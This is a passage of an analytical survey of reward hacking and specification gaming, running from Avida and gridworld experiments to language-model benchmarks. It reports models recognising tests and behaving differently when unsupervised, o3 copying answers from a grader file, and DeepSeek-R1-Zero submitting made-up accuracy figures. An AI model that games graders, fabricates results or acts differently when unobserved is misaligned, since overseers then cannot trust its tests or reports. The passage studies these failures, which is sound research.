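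Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what models notice without prompting, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The figures also partly reflect writing style. In a separate experiment, the identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Every judge model rated the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

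Recognizing a test also affects what models do. Li and colleagues cite several groups, including Anthropic in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, that changed models' safety-relevant behavior by altering the internal activations associated with test awareness. A model that recognizes a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because its actions in a simulation harm nobody. It might also underperform deliberately, or use what it knows about the benchmark to cheat.

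### Whether the Avida case predicted this

The Avida story was in print six years before Claude 3 Opus made its remark, and the 2017 gridworld suite tested whether agents act differently when their supervisor is absent. So toy research predicted that trained systems might behave differently under observation. But people do this too, so the prediction deserves little credit. One study that Li and colleagues cite names the effect in language models after the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to change their behavior when observed.

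Ofria's filter deleted every organism that showed its speed in the test, so it selected directly for hiding. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that metagaming reasoning emerged in o3 purely from RL aimed at capabilities. That training presumably had no such filter, but it did have graders, and a model that thinks about how a grader will score its answer may well score higher. Both processes favored systems whose behavior depended on how they were measured, but for o3 this didn't have to involve hiding anything.

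The starting points differ even more, because Avida had to produce its input-dependent organisms by random mutation, while a language model begins with a reasonable chance of raising the possibility of a test, as people do in the text it learned from. On the calculation in the previous section, RL would only have to amplify a common behavior, which is much easier than discovering a rare one. The rise during training fits that account, but it could also reflect a change in what models write down. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared models before and after RL in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. After RL, the models more often mentioned features of their environment that made gaming possible, but the comparison could not show whether they reasoned about these features more or only wrote down more of their reasoning.

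The Avida case suggests that a system can behave differently in tests without thinking about tests, a possibility that experience with people would not suggest. Someone with only human cheating in mind would look for a suspicious remark in the chain of thought, but Avida is a reason to compare behavior inside and outside tests, whatever the model writes. Li and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They report that models without a reasoning stage mention evaluations less than 1% of the time, but do not obviously behave as though they were unaware of them. This evidence is suggestive at best, and a proper check would need records of how the same models behave in ordinary use.

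Current researchers use fixes similar to Ofria's. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made some of their test settings realistic partly because of evaluation awareness, much as Ofria matched his test inputs to ordinary ones. A method from OpenAI goes further by starting from a real conversation, removing the last response and having a different model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still had an influence, even when they replaced the last nine messages.

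Even perfectly realistic tests would not solve the problem posed by the organisms that performed a task only some of the time. A model that misbehaves in one response out of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of producing 500 independent test responses without misbehaving, even if it doesn't recognize the test. Ofria's final fix corresponds to monitoring models in ordinary use, which is harder than monitoring his organisms, whose replication rate he could track automatically.

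### From surprising organisms to open-ended AI

Lehman and Clune, with Adrien Ecoffet, later asked what such surprises imply for AI produced by open-ended search. They argue that in ordinary training the incentive translates the goal almost directly, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something useful, among many other things. They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't specify what anyone will make.

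They doubt that tighter control is always desirable. Most of what people value, such as justice and intellectual life, exists because humans stopped caring only about survival and reproduction. A designer who forced agents to follow only the search's incentives might lose the most valuable results.

The evidence they cite on whether people can steer evolution is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to get more honey out of bees led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were supposed to solve.

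Open-ended search may have higher-level regularities. To look for them, Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a while, splitting it into several copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge. If the copies produced similar results, some features of the outcome would be predictable even if nobody could trace the steps that led to it.

The earlier collection contains some results of this kind. Richard Lenski and colleagues ran many Avida populations to see whether they would evolve a complex function that checks if two numbers are equal. About half of them did, using between 17 and 43 instructions, and no two solutions were alike. Someone who had seen the first few runs could have estimated the next run's chance of success but could not have predicted its code. In another case, researchers let populations evolve their own mutation rate and expected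 it to settle at a useful level. According to Clune, evolution almost always switched mutation off, because most mutations are harmful in the short run.

Some regularities exist in small worlds, mostly about what kind of outcome to expect. It is less clear that they would carry over to searches in which a language model proposes the changes, since the model has a human prior.

### What a collection of surprises leaves out

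The organizers asked for surprising stories and published what they called their greatest hits. As with the examples from Krakovna and colleagues, nobody counted the experiments that went as expected. The total number of experiments is unknown, so the 90 submissions could represent 9% of 1,000 experiments or 0.09% of 100,000. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and variety of stories that surprise is common, but a large field could produce many varied stories even if surprises were rare. They also suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised, which would be more informative than collecting more stories.

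Other biases make surprises look rarer than they are. Many stories were never published, and some were lost when the careers of the people who knew them ended. Clune said that a badly chosen reward function causes trouble almost daily in his research. More importantly, the collection contains only exploits that somebody noticed. Ofria found his because he happened to be tracking the replication rate, which was supposed to stay flat. If the organisms had evaded the test without changing that rate, he would not have noticed.

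Some surprises also reveal more about programming than about optimization. In *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 article, the physicist Christoph Adami, another of Avida's creators, recalled that his team would leave early versions of the platform running overnight and find in the morning that a bug had sent evolution in a strange direction. Such cases are relevant to frontier systems if their training environments have bugs too. They probably do, but those bugs are flaws in the environments, and better engineering could fix them.

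Researchers fixed many of the problems once they noticed them. In one experiment, neural networks appeared to learn which foods were poisonous, but they had only learned that food and poison always alternated. Randomizing the order solved this. In another case, fixing one exploit led to another. Physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon got a solution with every atom at the same point. They corrected their model, got a solution that broke a different physical law, and ended the collaboration.

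In most of these cases, the experimenters did not foresee the behavior but understood it soon after they looked at it. This is less reassuring for a system that behaves differently when it is being observed.

### Whether evolution is the wrong comparison

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution is a poor guide to how AI will develop. He is responding to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many areas and the techniques that kept it aligned with human wishes stop working. People who expect this often point out that evolution took a very long time to build the human brain, and that human abilities then grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

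Pope thinks this happened because of a bottleneck specific to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it learned is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the genes. Once humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

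AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model directly, rather than letting a model learn for billions of steps, deleting it, and slightly adjusting the starting point for the next one. So there is no comparable amount of wasted learning whose recovery could cause a sudden jump. Pope still considers fast progress possible, for instance if AI contributes to AI research or gathers its own training data. But he would predict its effects from experiments on current systems and ignore evolution altogether.

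He makes a similar objection to the argument that humans betrayed evolution's "goal" by inventing birth control, which Ecoffet and colleagues use as an example. Each brain learns from scratch in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data than like one model before and after its release. The analogy would be good if people had learned their desires in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one.

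A reader replied that humans seem to have had at least two sharp left turns. Pope's account may explain how behaviorally modern humans arose, but their capabilities jumped again once enough of them lived together. The reader suspects that this has more to do with general facts about human intelligence than with any particular mechanism. If so, something similar could happen with AI. This is a fair challenge to the claim that nothing remains to be explained, but the reply is only a few sentences long and the reader doesn't specify which general facts, so it gives little reason to expect the same of AI.

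Pope's argument weakens the Avida case much less, because that argument depends on a fast learning process running inside a slow one, and Avida's organisms don't learn during their lives. By his own standard, an analogy is only as good as the match between mechanisms. Ofria filtered organisms by testing them in one setting, then released them into another, and the organisms responded to the difference. Developers do something fairly similar when they use test results to decide how to train a model and then release it.

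Pope also expects that training a model to do something in one circumstance will mainly make it do similar things in similar circumstances. He sees this as a reason for optimism about alignment. But if a model can tell tests from ordinary use as well as Claude Opus 4.6 can, the good behavior it learns in tests might carry over most reliably to other tests.

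## The boat race, from video game to language model

Researchers studied one surprising toy behavior in a video game and then in a gridworld, where they later tested language models. This allows a fairly clean comparison between agents that start out random and agents first trained on human data, because the gridworld's reward rule stayed the same when the agents changed.

### A boat that scored without finishing

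In 2016, OpenAI was training RL agents on racing games, including CoastRunners, in which players steer boats around a course and earn points by hitting targets along the way. The game does not directly reward progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

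The agent found a lagoon where it could steer the boat in a wide circle and knock over three targets, reaching each one just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, the agent scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies that draw on human behavior. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish. People could rate its attempts, and even a little feedback might have prevented the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games, infer that racing games are usually about finishing, and apply that "common sense" to this one. They warned that such common sense could mislead. An agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving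 the road is never a big deal. The post that introduced the boat also contains an early version of the human-data argument, nine years before Amodei's essay on humanlike motivations.

### The race as a grid

Leike and colleagues turned the boat race into a gridworld in 2017. The boat moves one tile at a time around a circular track. The agent loses 1 point with each step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It learns from this observed reward. The designers want the boat to travel clockwise, so a second score, which the agent never sees, measures clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion. Leike and colleagues call this score the performance function, and later work calls it the hidden reward.

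The loophole is to step onto an arrow tile and back off again, which takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, or half a point per step. Leike and colleagues report that driving laps earns the same amount per step, which implies an arrow on every second tile. Over 50 steps, both strategies earn about 25 points of observed reward. If each clockwise step counts for one point, the laps earn a hidden reward of 50 and the back-and-forth loop earns zero.

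They explain the loophole by noting that the reward is not potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, the designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns

Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, these rewards add up to the last potential minus the first, so returning to the same state earns nothing from them. If the boat race worked this way, stepping back off an arrow would take away the 3 points earned by stepping onto it, and the boat would lose 2 points on each loop. The state would also have to include the number of laps completed. Otherwise a full lap, which returns the boat to its starting tile, would earn nothing either.

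Leike and colleagues trained two RL agents with small neural networks, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to move back and forth on the track instead of completing laps. The researchers acknowledged that the test might seem unfair, since the agent gets no information that this is a worse way to earn points than racing. They wrote that an agent would ideally "charitably infer our intentions". However, an agent that starts from random weights has almost nothing to infer them from.

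The grid also leaves out part of the original problem. In CoastRunners, circling scored more than racing, while in the grid the two are tied.

### An agent that knows what a race is

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents avoid this kind of failure. A language agent, in their sense, is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to choose its actions and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in a file of ordinary sentences. For a boat race, its designer can write "Try to win the race" instead of turning the goal into a formula, and the agent would have no reason to circle around hitting targets. Likewise, an agent asked to put red Lego bricks on top of blue ones wouldn't flip the red ones over, because models like GPT-4 have learned that this is a bad way to stack bricks.

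Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a parallel argument about goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn reward during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in levels that had many chests and few keys. In new levels with many keys and few chests, the agent acted as though collecting keys was a goal in itself. During training, pursuing keys would have led to much the same behavior as pursuing open chests, so the reward did little to distinguish the two goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predict that a language agent would collect only as many keys as it needed if told that the goal was to open chests and that keys were useful for this.

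They give considerable weight to these arguments and to the claim that language agents are interpretable. Starting from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, they put the risk that humans permanently lose control of advanced AI, if it is built, at about 10%. In their two worked examples, the spread of language agents reduces this risk to 0.05% in one and 1.9% in the other.

The argument is plausible for an agent whose only objective is the sentence in its file. But if the underlying language model was trained with RL on flawed scores, it may have learned to look for loopholes regardless of that sentence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a model with goals of its own, and reply that its weights don't change while the agent is running and that it doesn't know its answers are driving an agent. Neither point rules out habits the model acquired earlier. They also expected language agents to struggle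 with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and suggested adding RL modules for narrow tasks. Developers have since applied a great deal of RL to the language models themselves.

### Language models on the same track

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each environment. At every step, the model received the grid as text characters, along with its last four observations and actions. In the prompt, the researchers told the model which character represented it and which four moves it could make, and asked it to reason before choosing one. They didn't mention a goal, a reward or safety, partly so that the models would treat the environments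 as new.

The table shows the boat race scores. The top two rows are calculated from the rules, and the bottom rows come from a separate RL experiment.

| Player | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect back-and-forth loop (calculated) | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
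| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before RL | −24.20 | −23.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL | about 22 | near 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove almost perfect laps, though no one had told it this was a race. It apparently worked out the task from the arrows and the shape of the track, much as Leike and colleagues had hoped an agent might. Çağatan and Zhao contrast it with GPT-5-mini, which in one episode they examine began stepping back and forth between two tiles after step 36. It noted in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but continued. They interpret this as exploiting the reward.

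### Gaming or poor play

GPT-5-mini, which looped, earned less observed reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. This is hard to see from the maximum of about 50 that Çağatan and Zhao list, because that figure is for the original 100-step episodes. The maximum in 50 steps is about 25, so Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned nearly all the available observed reward and GPT-5-mini earned well under half.

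The two scores allow a rough estimate of what GPT-5-mini was doing. Fifty steps subtract 50 points, so an observed reward of 9.43 requires about 20 clockwise entries onto arrow tiles. Its net progress of 12.66 tiles accounts for only six. The other 14 or so must have come from stepping back and re-entering, which takes two steps each time. So on average, GPT-5-mini spent around half of each episode moving back and forth over arrow tiles.

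The movement does resemble the 2017 exploit, but the prompt never showed GPT-5-mini a score, so the model had no way of knowing that entering an arrow tile earned anything. It is hard to call this specification gaming when there was no stated objective and no good score. It seems more likely that the model was unsure what to do or lost track of where it was going. Its hidden reward also rose with extra reasoning, from 12.66 at the default setting to 21.2 at high effort. Çağatan and Zhao emphasize that both are far below 48.42 and see a stable tendency to exploit, but a weak player would also improve with more thought and still fall short.

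The evidence of gaming is even weaker for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, although Çağatan and Zhao call its hidden reward of −9.06 a clear exploit. The negative value means that, on balance, the model went the wrong way, and its observed reward was about 45 points below what it would have got by looping.

This model also provides the only direct test of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim about agents that know their goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, its hidden reward rose by 31 points to 21.96 and its observed reward to 6.82. They conclude that an unclear task isn't the main cause of the failure, since the model still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no instructions. But both scores rose together and remained low, which suggests limited skill at the game. The result mildly supports the 2023 claim.

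It is a weak test, though, because the model still had no information about the points. A stronger test would describe the scoring rule, ask for laps, and check whether the model circled anyway. It would also need more than one model, including some of the most capable, since both OpenAI models here are the small versions in their families.

### The supervisor, the tomatoes and the off-switch

The same question arises in the other gridworlds. In the absent-supervisor environment, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. A shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in about half of the episodes, and in those episodes the agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile. The hidden reward subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. In 2017, both RL agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

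GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39. The gaps were similar for Qwen3-235B-Thinking (25.80 and 12.30), Qwen3-235B-Instruct (22.49 and 5.39) and GPT-4.1-mini (14.81 and 0.41). The two rewards differ by 30 only when the model crosses the tile unsupervised, so GPT-5-mini's gap of 14.7 means it did so in about 49 of its 100 episodes. The other models did so in 45 to 57 episodes. All four models therefore crossed the tile almost every time the supervisor was absent.

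But according to Çağatan and Zhao, the models also preferred the shorter path when the supervisor was present. The environment is meant to detect agents that behave differently when unsupervised, and these models mostly behaved the same with or without supervision. Any agent that doesn't know the tile is forbidden and always takes the shortest path will have a gap of about 15.

The tomato environment comes closer to gaming the reward. The agent earns reward for each tomato that looks watered, and tomatoes dry out at random. If the agent steps onto a certain tile, a bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 13.26 and its hidden reward was 3.41. The observed and hidden rewards were 10.72 and 3.64 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 7.78 and 3.78 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it apparently never benefited from the bucket.

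Here the models could see the effect of the trick, because the grid in their prompt changed. Leike and colleagues had asked how an agent could tell the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as turning on a sprinkler. A model that had guessed it should water tomatoes might well stay on the bucket tile, believing it had succeeded. A person who saw only the characters in the grid might make the same mistake, so the gap is evidence that the observation was misleading, but only weak evidence that the models intended to cheat.

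A model can also score well while misunderstanding the environment. In the off-switch environment, a tile on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. Pressing a button disables the tile but makes the path longer. The designers want the agent to ignore the button. Qwen3-235B-Thinking ignored it and earned a hidden reward of 41.27, close to the maximum. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. After being frozen, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

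### What RL added

Çağatan and Zhao also used the GRPO algorithm to train smaller language models directly on the observed reward. These were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four played very badly, and none showed the kind of gap that appeared later.

In the boat race, models of every size learned the loop. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22 while the hidden reward ended near zero. Those scores require about 24 clockwise entries onto arrow tiles in 50 steps with almost no net progress, so these models were doing what the 2017 agents did. The gridworld result correctly predicted that language models trained on this reward would fail and how they would fail, but it did not predict what Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without such training.

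Whether this is reward hacking depends on the definition. The trained 7-billion-parameter model had a higher observed reward than GPT-5-mini but a lower hidden reward, and under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, one such pair is enough to make a proxy hackable. Under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, this isn't reward hacking if the base policy is the model before RL, because training raised the hidden reward from −23.08 to about zero by teaching the model to stop going the wrong way, though not to race.

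Çağatan and Zhao attribute the looping to poor exploration. In their account, the models could already read the grid well enough to head for the nearest reward, so they settled on the loop before trying a lap. That probably explains why the loop came first. But better exploration wouldn't necessarily have helped, because laps earn no more observed reward than the loop. When two strategies earn equal rewards, training with a KL penalty leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. A model like Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which already drives laps, might keep driving them under the same reward, but the experiment didn't include RL on such a model.

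A harder test would make the loop score higher than driving laps, as it did in CoastRunners. If only every fourth tile had an arrow, four steps of a lap would earn 3 − 4 = −1 point, while the loop would still earn 1 point every two steps. Training on this version, with a model that starts out driving laps, would show how much optimization pressure it takes to make the model abandon them.

The reward in the absent-supervisor environment favors the wrong behavior because the safe path is longer. Çağatan and Zhao tried a prompt that encouraged exploration. The model explored more at first but converged on the shortcut once it found it. A longer history made no difference, and neither did GiGPO, an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps. These failures would be expected if the reward is the problem, since even an agent that has tried everything will prefer the shortcut when unsupervised.

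Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, which fits an agent that always takes the shortcut, whether or not it is supervised. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden. An agent that always crosses the tile loses 30 points in half of its episodes, so its observed reward must average below 50 − 15 = 35. The larger model must therefore have avoided the tile in many supervised episodes, but the 15-point gap between its two rewards means that it still crossed in nearly all the unsupervised ones. It seems to have failed differently from the smaller model, by learning to change its behavior when supervised, as the 2017 agents did. Çağatan and Zhao don't draw this conclusion, which relies on rounded scores from training that they stopped before it converged.

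RL also produced a new surprise in the island environment, where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water, and entering either ends the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao think that they mistook it for the goal, and that training reinforced the mistake because the agent loses a point per step, so entering the water quickly scores better than wandering for 50 steps. At 14 billion parameters, one run learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum, but other runs did not. Much the same explanation could have applied in 2017 to an agent that started from random weights.

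### When the models have read the stories

A language model's training data may include descriptions of the tests it is given. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures, reproduces OpenAI's post about the boat. An article from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, retells the story for general readers, and Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) uses it to teach students about value alignment. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) explained the gridworlds to the public, and the code that Leike and colleagues released lists the boat race file next to a question about agents that exploit misspecified rewards. Models trained on a large part of the public web have probably processed several of these pages.

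This affects Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument. The flipped brick and the circling boat were in print years before GPT-4. GPT-4's correct answer that flipping a brick is a bad way to stack it may therefore come partly from accounts of the robot in its training data. So correct answers about famous examples are poor evidence that a model will detect a loophole nobody has described.

Reading about an exploit could make a model either more or less likely to use it. A description in human text can make the model more likely to try the trick before RL training starts, which makes it far easier for RL to find. But most accounts of the boat present its circling as a failure, so a model may also learn that someone who wants a race does not want the boat to circle. The Manhattan Institute article, however, explains that players don't need to cross the finish line to win, which makes the circling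 sound more like clever play than a mistake.

Çağatan and Zhao tried to limit the problem by leaving the rules and the names of the environments out of the prompt, but they kept the original text grids, which a model could recognize. Qwen3-235B-Thinking may have driven laps because it inferred the purpose of a circular track, or because it had learned how this test is scored.

Some evidence suggests that the models did not recognize these environments. The same model mistook the interruption tile for something to collect, which would be unlikely if it knew that environment. The other three models played the boat race badly, though a model that remembered the published exploit could have earned the full observed reward by alternating between two moves. But a model might recognize one grid and not another, and a model that knows about the exploit might still not recognize the boat race from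 a few rows of characters.

Researchers could check this directly by changing the test's superficial details. They could reverse the track, replace the arrows with unfamiliar symbols explained in the prompt, or give the same rules a different setting, such as a delivery route. A model that had inferred the goal should still do well, while one that had memorized the grid should do worse. The claim about keys and chests needs a similar check. None of the nine gridworlds tests it, and a new version could use objects that don't appear in any published example.

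## Whether more capable systems game their objectives more

Language models of every size learned through RL to loop in the boat race, so that experiment doesn't show whether more capable systems game their objectives more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the question in toy environments by making agents more capable while keeping the same flawed reward. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and sometimes the change was sudden. Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to increase as developers put more resources into training, unless someone found countermeasures.

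Researchers have since measured gaming in dozens of language models. Some studies find more of it in more capable models and others find less, largely because they define capability and gaming differently.

### Nine flawed rewards

The traffic simulator mixed a few self-driving cars with cars that followed a standard model of human driving. In a COVID simulator, an agent decided each day whether to tighten, relax or keep social-distancing rules for a population modeled on Austin, Texas. Another agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last environment was Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

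Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured something different from what the designer wanted, and some measured the right thing in only part of the simulation.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
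| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
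| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The experiments mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell at a phase transition, a size beyond which the agent switched strategies.

### The car that never merged

The clearest phase transition occurred in a traffic simulation where the proxy rewards high average speed instead of short commutes. Simulated humans drive the cars on the highway, and RL controls the cars on the ramp. With a small network, a ramp car merges and the cars around it slow down slightly. With a larger network, the car stops on the ramp and never merges, so nobody on the highway has to brake. Laidlaw and colleagues later used this blocked on-ramp as an example.

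A made-up example shows how stopping a car on the ramp can raise the average speed but lengthen the average commute. Suppose there are ten cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and the route is 3 kilometers long. If the ramp car merges, all eleven travel at 25 meters per second and arrive after 120 seconds. If it stops, the other ten travel at 30 meters per second and arrive after 100 seconds. The average speed rises from 25 to 27.3 meters per second, even with the stopped car counted as zero. But if the people in the ramp car take ten minutes to arrive, the average commute rises from 120 seconds to about 145.

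The change was sudden probably because no series of small improvements leads from merging well to not merging at all, since a car that hesitates on the ramp and then merges still slows the traffic. Someone who saw only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging and had no hint of what the larger networks would do.

Pan and colleagues tested whether software could detect such changes by comparing a network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Every detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

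### The four cases without a fall

In four of the nine cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward, even though every proxy was flawed. The true reward fell for one of the four proxies with the wrong weights, and for four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing in only part of the simulation. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the type of flaw matters as well as the agent's capability.

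In one of the Riverraid cases, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks shot less, which should have cost them points. But they also flew better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so the proxy and the true reward rose together. However, some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.

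The type of capability mattered too. In the Riverraid case with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists no fall for that proxy. In the traffic simulator, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. Better information had a weaker effect, as giving the COVID agent more test results lowered the true reward only slightly.

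Some of the five falls are less alarming than the blocked ramp. In the COVID simulator, the larger network tightened the rules earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did worse on the true reward only because that reward included a political penalty for imposing rules before people could see many infections. Many people would prefer its policy. The larger glucose network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but it spent more on insulin than it saved in emergency visits.

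The toy evidence therefore supports a moderate forecast, in which capability often makes gaming worse, sometimes suddenly, but in many cases does not.

### What RL does to the rate

The most direct test in language models is to compare the same model before and after RL. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with four pairs of open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They used eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend.

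In one setting, a customer-service agent must send every customer a link for rating its work, and it games the specification if it omits the link more often for angry customers than for satisfied ones. In another, a file that should contain a task is empty, and the model can pass a loose check by inventing a summary of an article it has never seen. Two more settings use programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so a model can pass every test only by writing code that produces that answer.

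Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. The smallest rise was in OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate reasoning written by two RL-trained models. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 43% in settings without coding and by 301% in settings with it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that coding stands out because much of the RL was on coding tasks. The models may have learned similar exploits there, or RL may have given them a style of reasoning that makes gaming more likely in general. They also report that the earlier models sometimes struggled too much with the more complicated settings to be able to cheat. Part of the increase may therefore come from greater competence rather than greater willingness to cheat.

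Giving a trained model more time to reason had a smaller effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with high effort. So if extra reasoning is a kind of capability, it has no simple relationship with gaming.

### Models that do equally well and game at different rates

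*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on multi-step jobs such as searching logs or building a small prediction model. These jobs can be solved honestly, unlike the programming problems with a wrong test. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found a grader file that contained the answers and copied them in two calls. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file.

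The table shows nine of the models. The harder versions of the tasks have the same exploits, but solving them honestly takes more work.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
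| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 exploited the standard tasks. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the exploit rate is only about 0.26. This may overstate the link between exploiting and honest skill, because a run that reached the right answer by an exploit still counts as solved.

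Thaman finds that the type of training is a better guide to exploit rates. Rates were highest in models whose later training was mostly RL, like o3 and R1-Zero. The strongest evidence is the comparison between R1-Zero and V3, which share an architecture and pretraining data. V3's later training mainly involved imitating good answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, with a similar gap in each of four kinds of task.

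This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, as Thaman acknowledges. R1-Zero had more RL than V3, but it also had no training on examples of good behavior, and either difference could have raised the rate. RL also need not lead to frequent exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both went through RL, as part of a broader process that also aimed at safety and helpfulness, and their exploit rates on the standard tasks were zero.

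On the harder tasks, the exploit rate rose in all 13 models, including the two that had been at zero, though the increases for those two are too small to be statistically significant individually. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when the honest solution becomes complicated compared with the shortcut. If so, a low rate on easy tasks is a poor predictor of the rate on difficult ones.

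### Benchmarks on which stronger models look better

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about capability. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent could see a set of tests that checked features one at a time, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination. They measured reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

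Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gap was larger for bigger programs, rising at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution.

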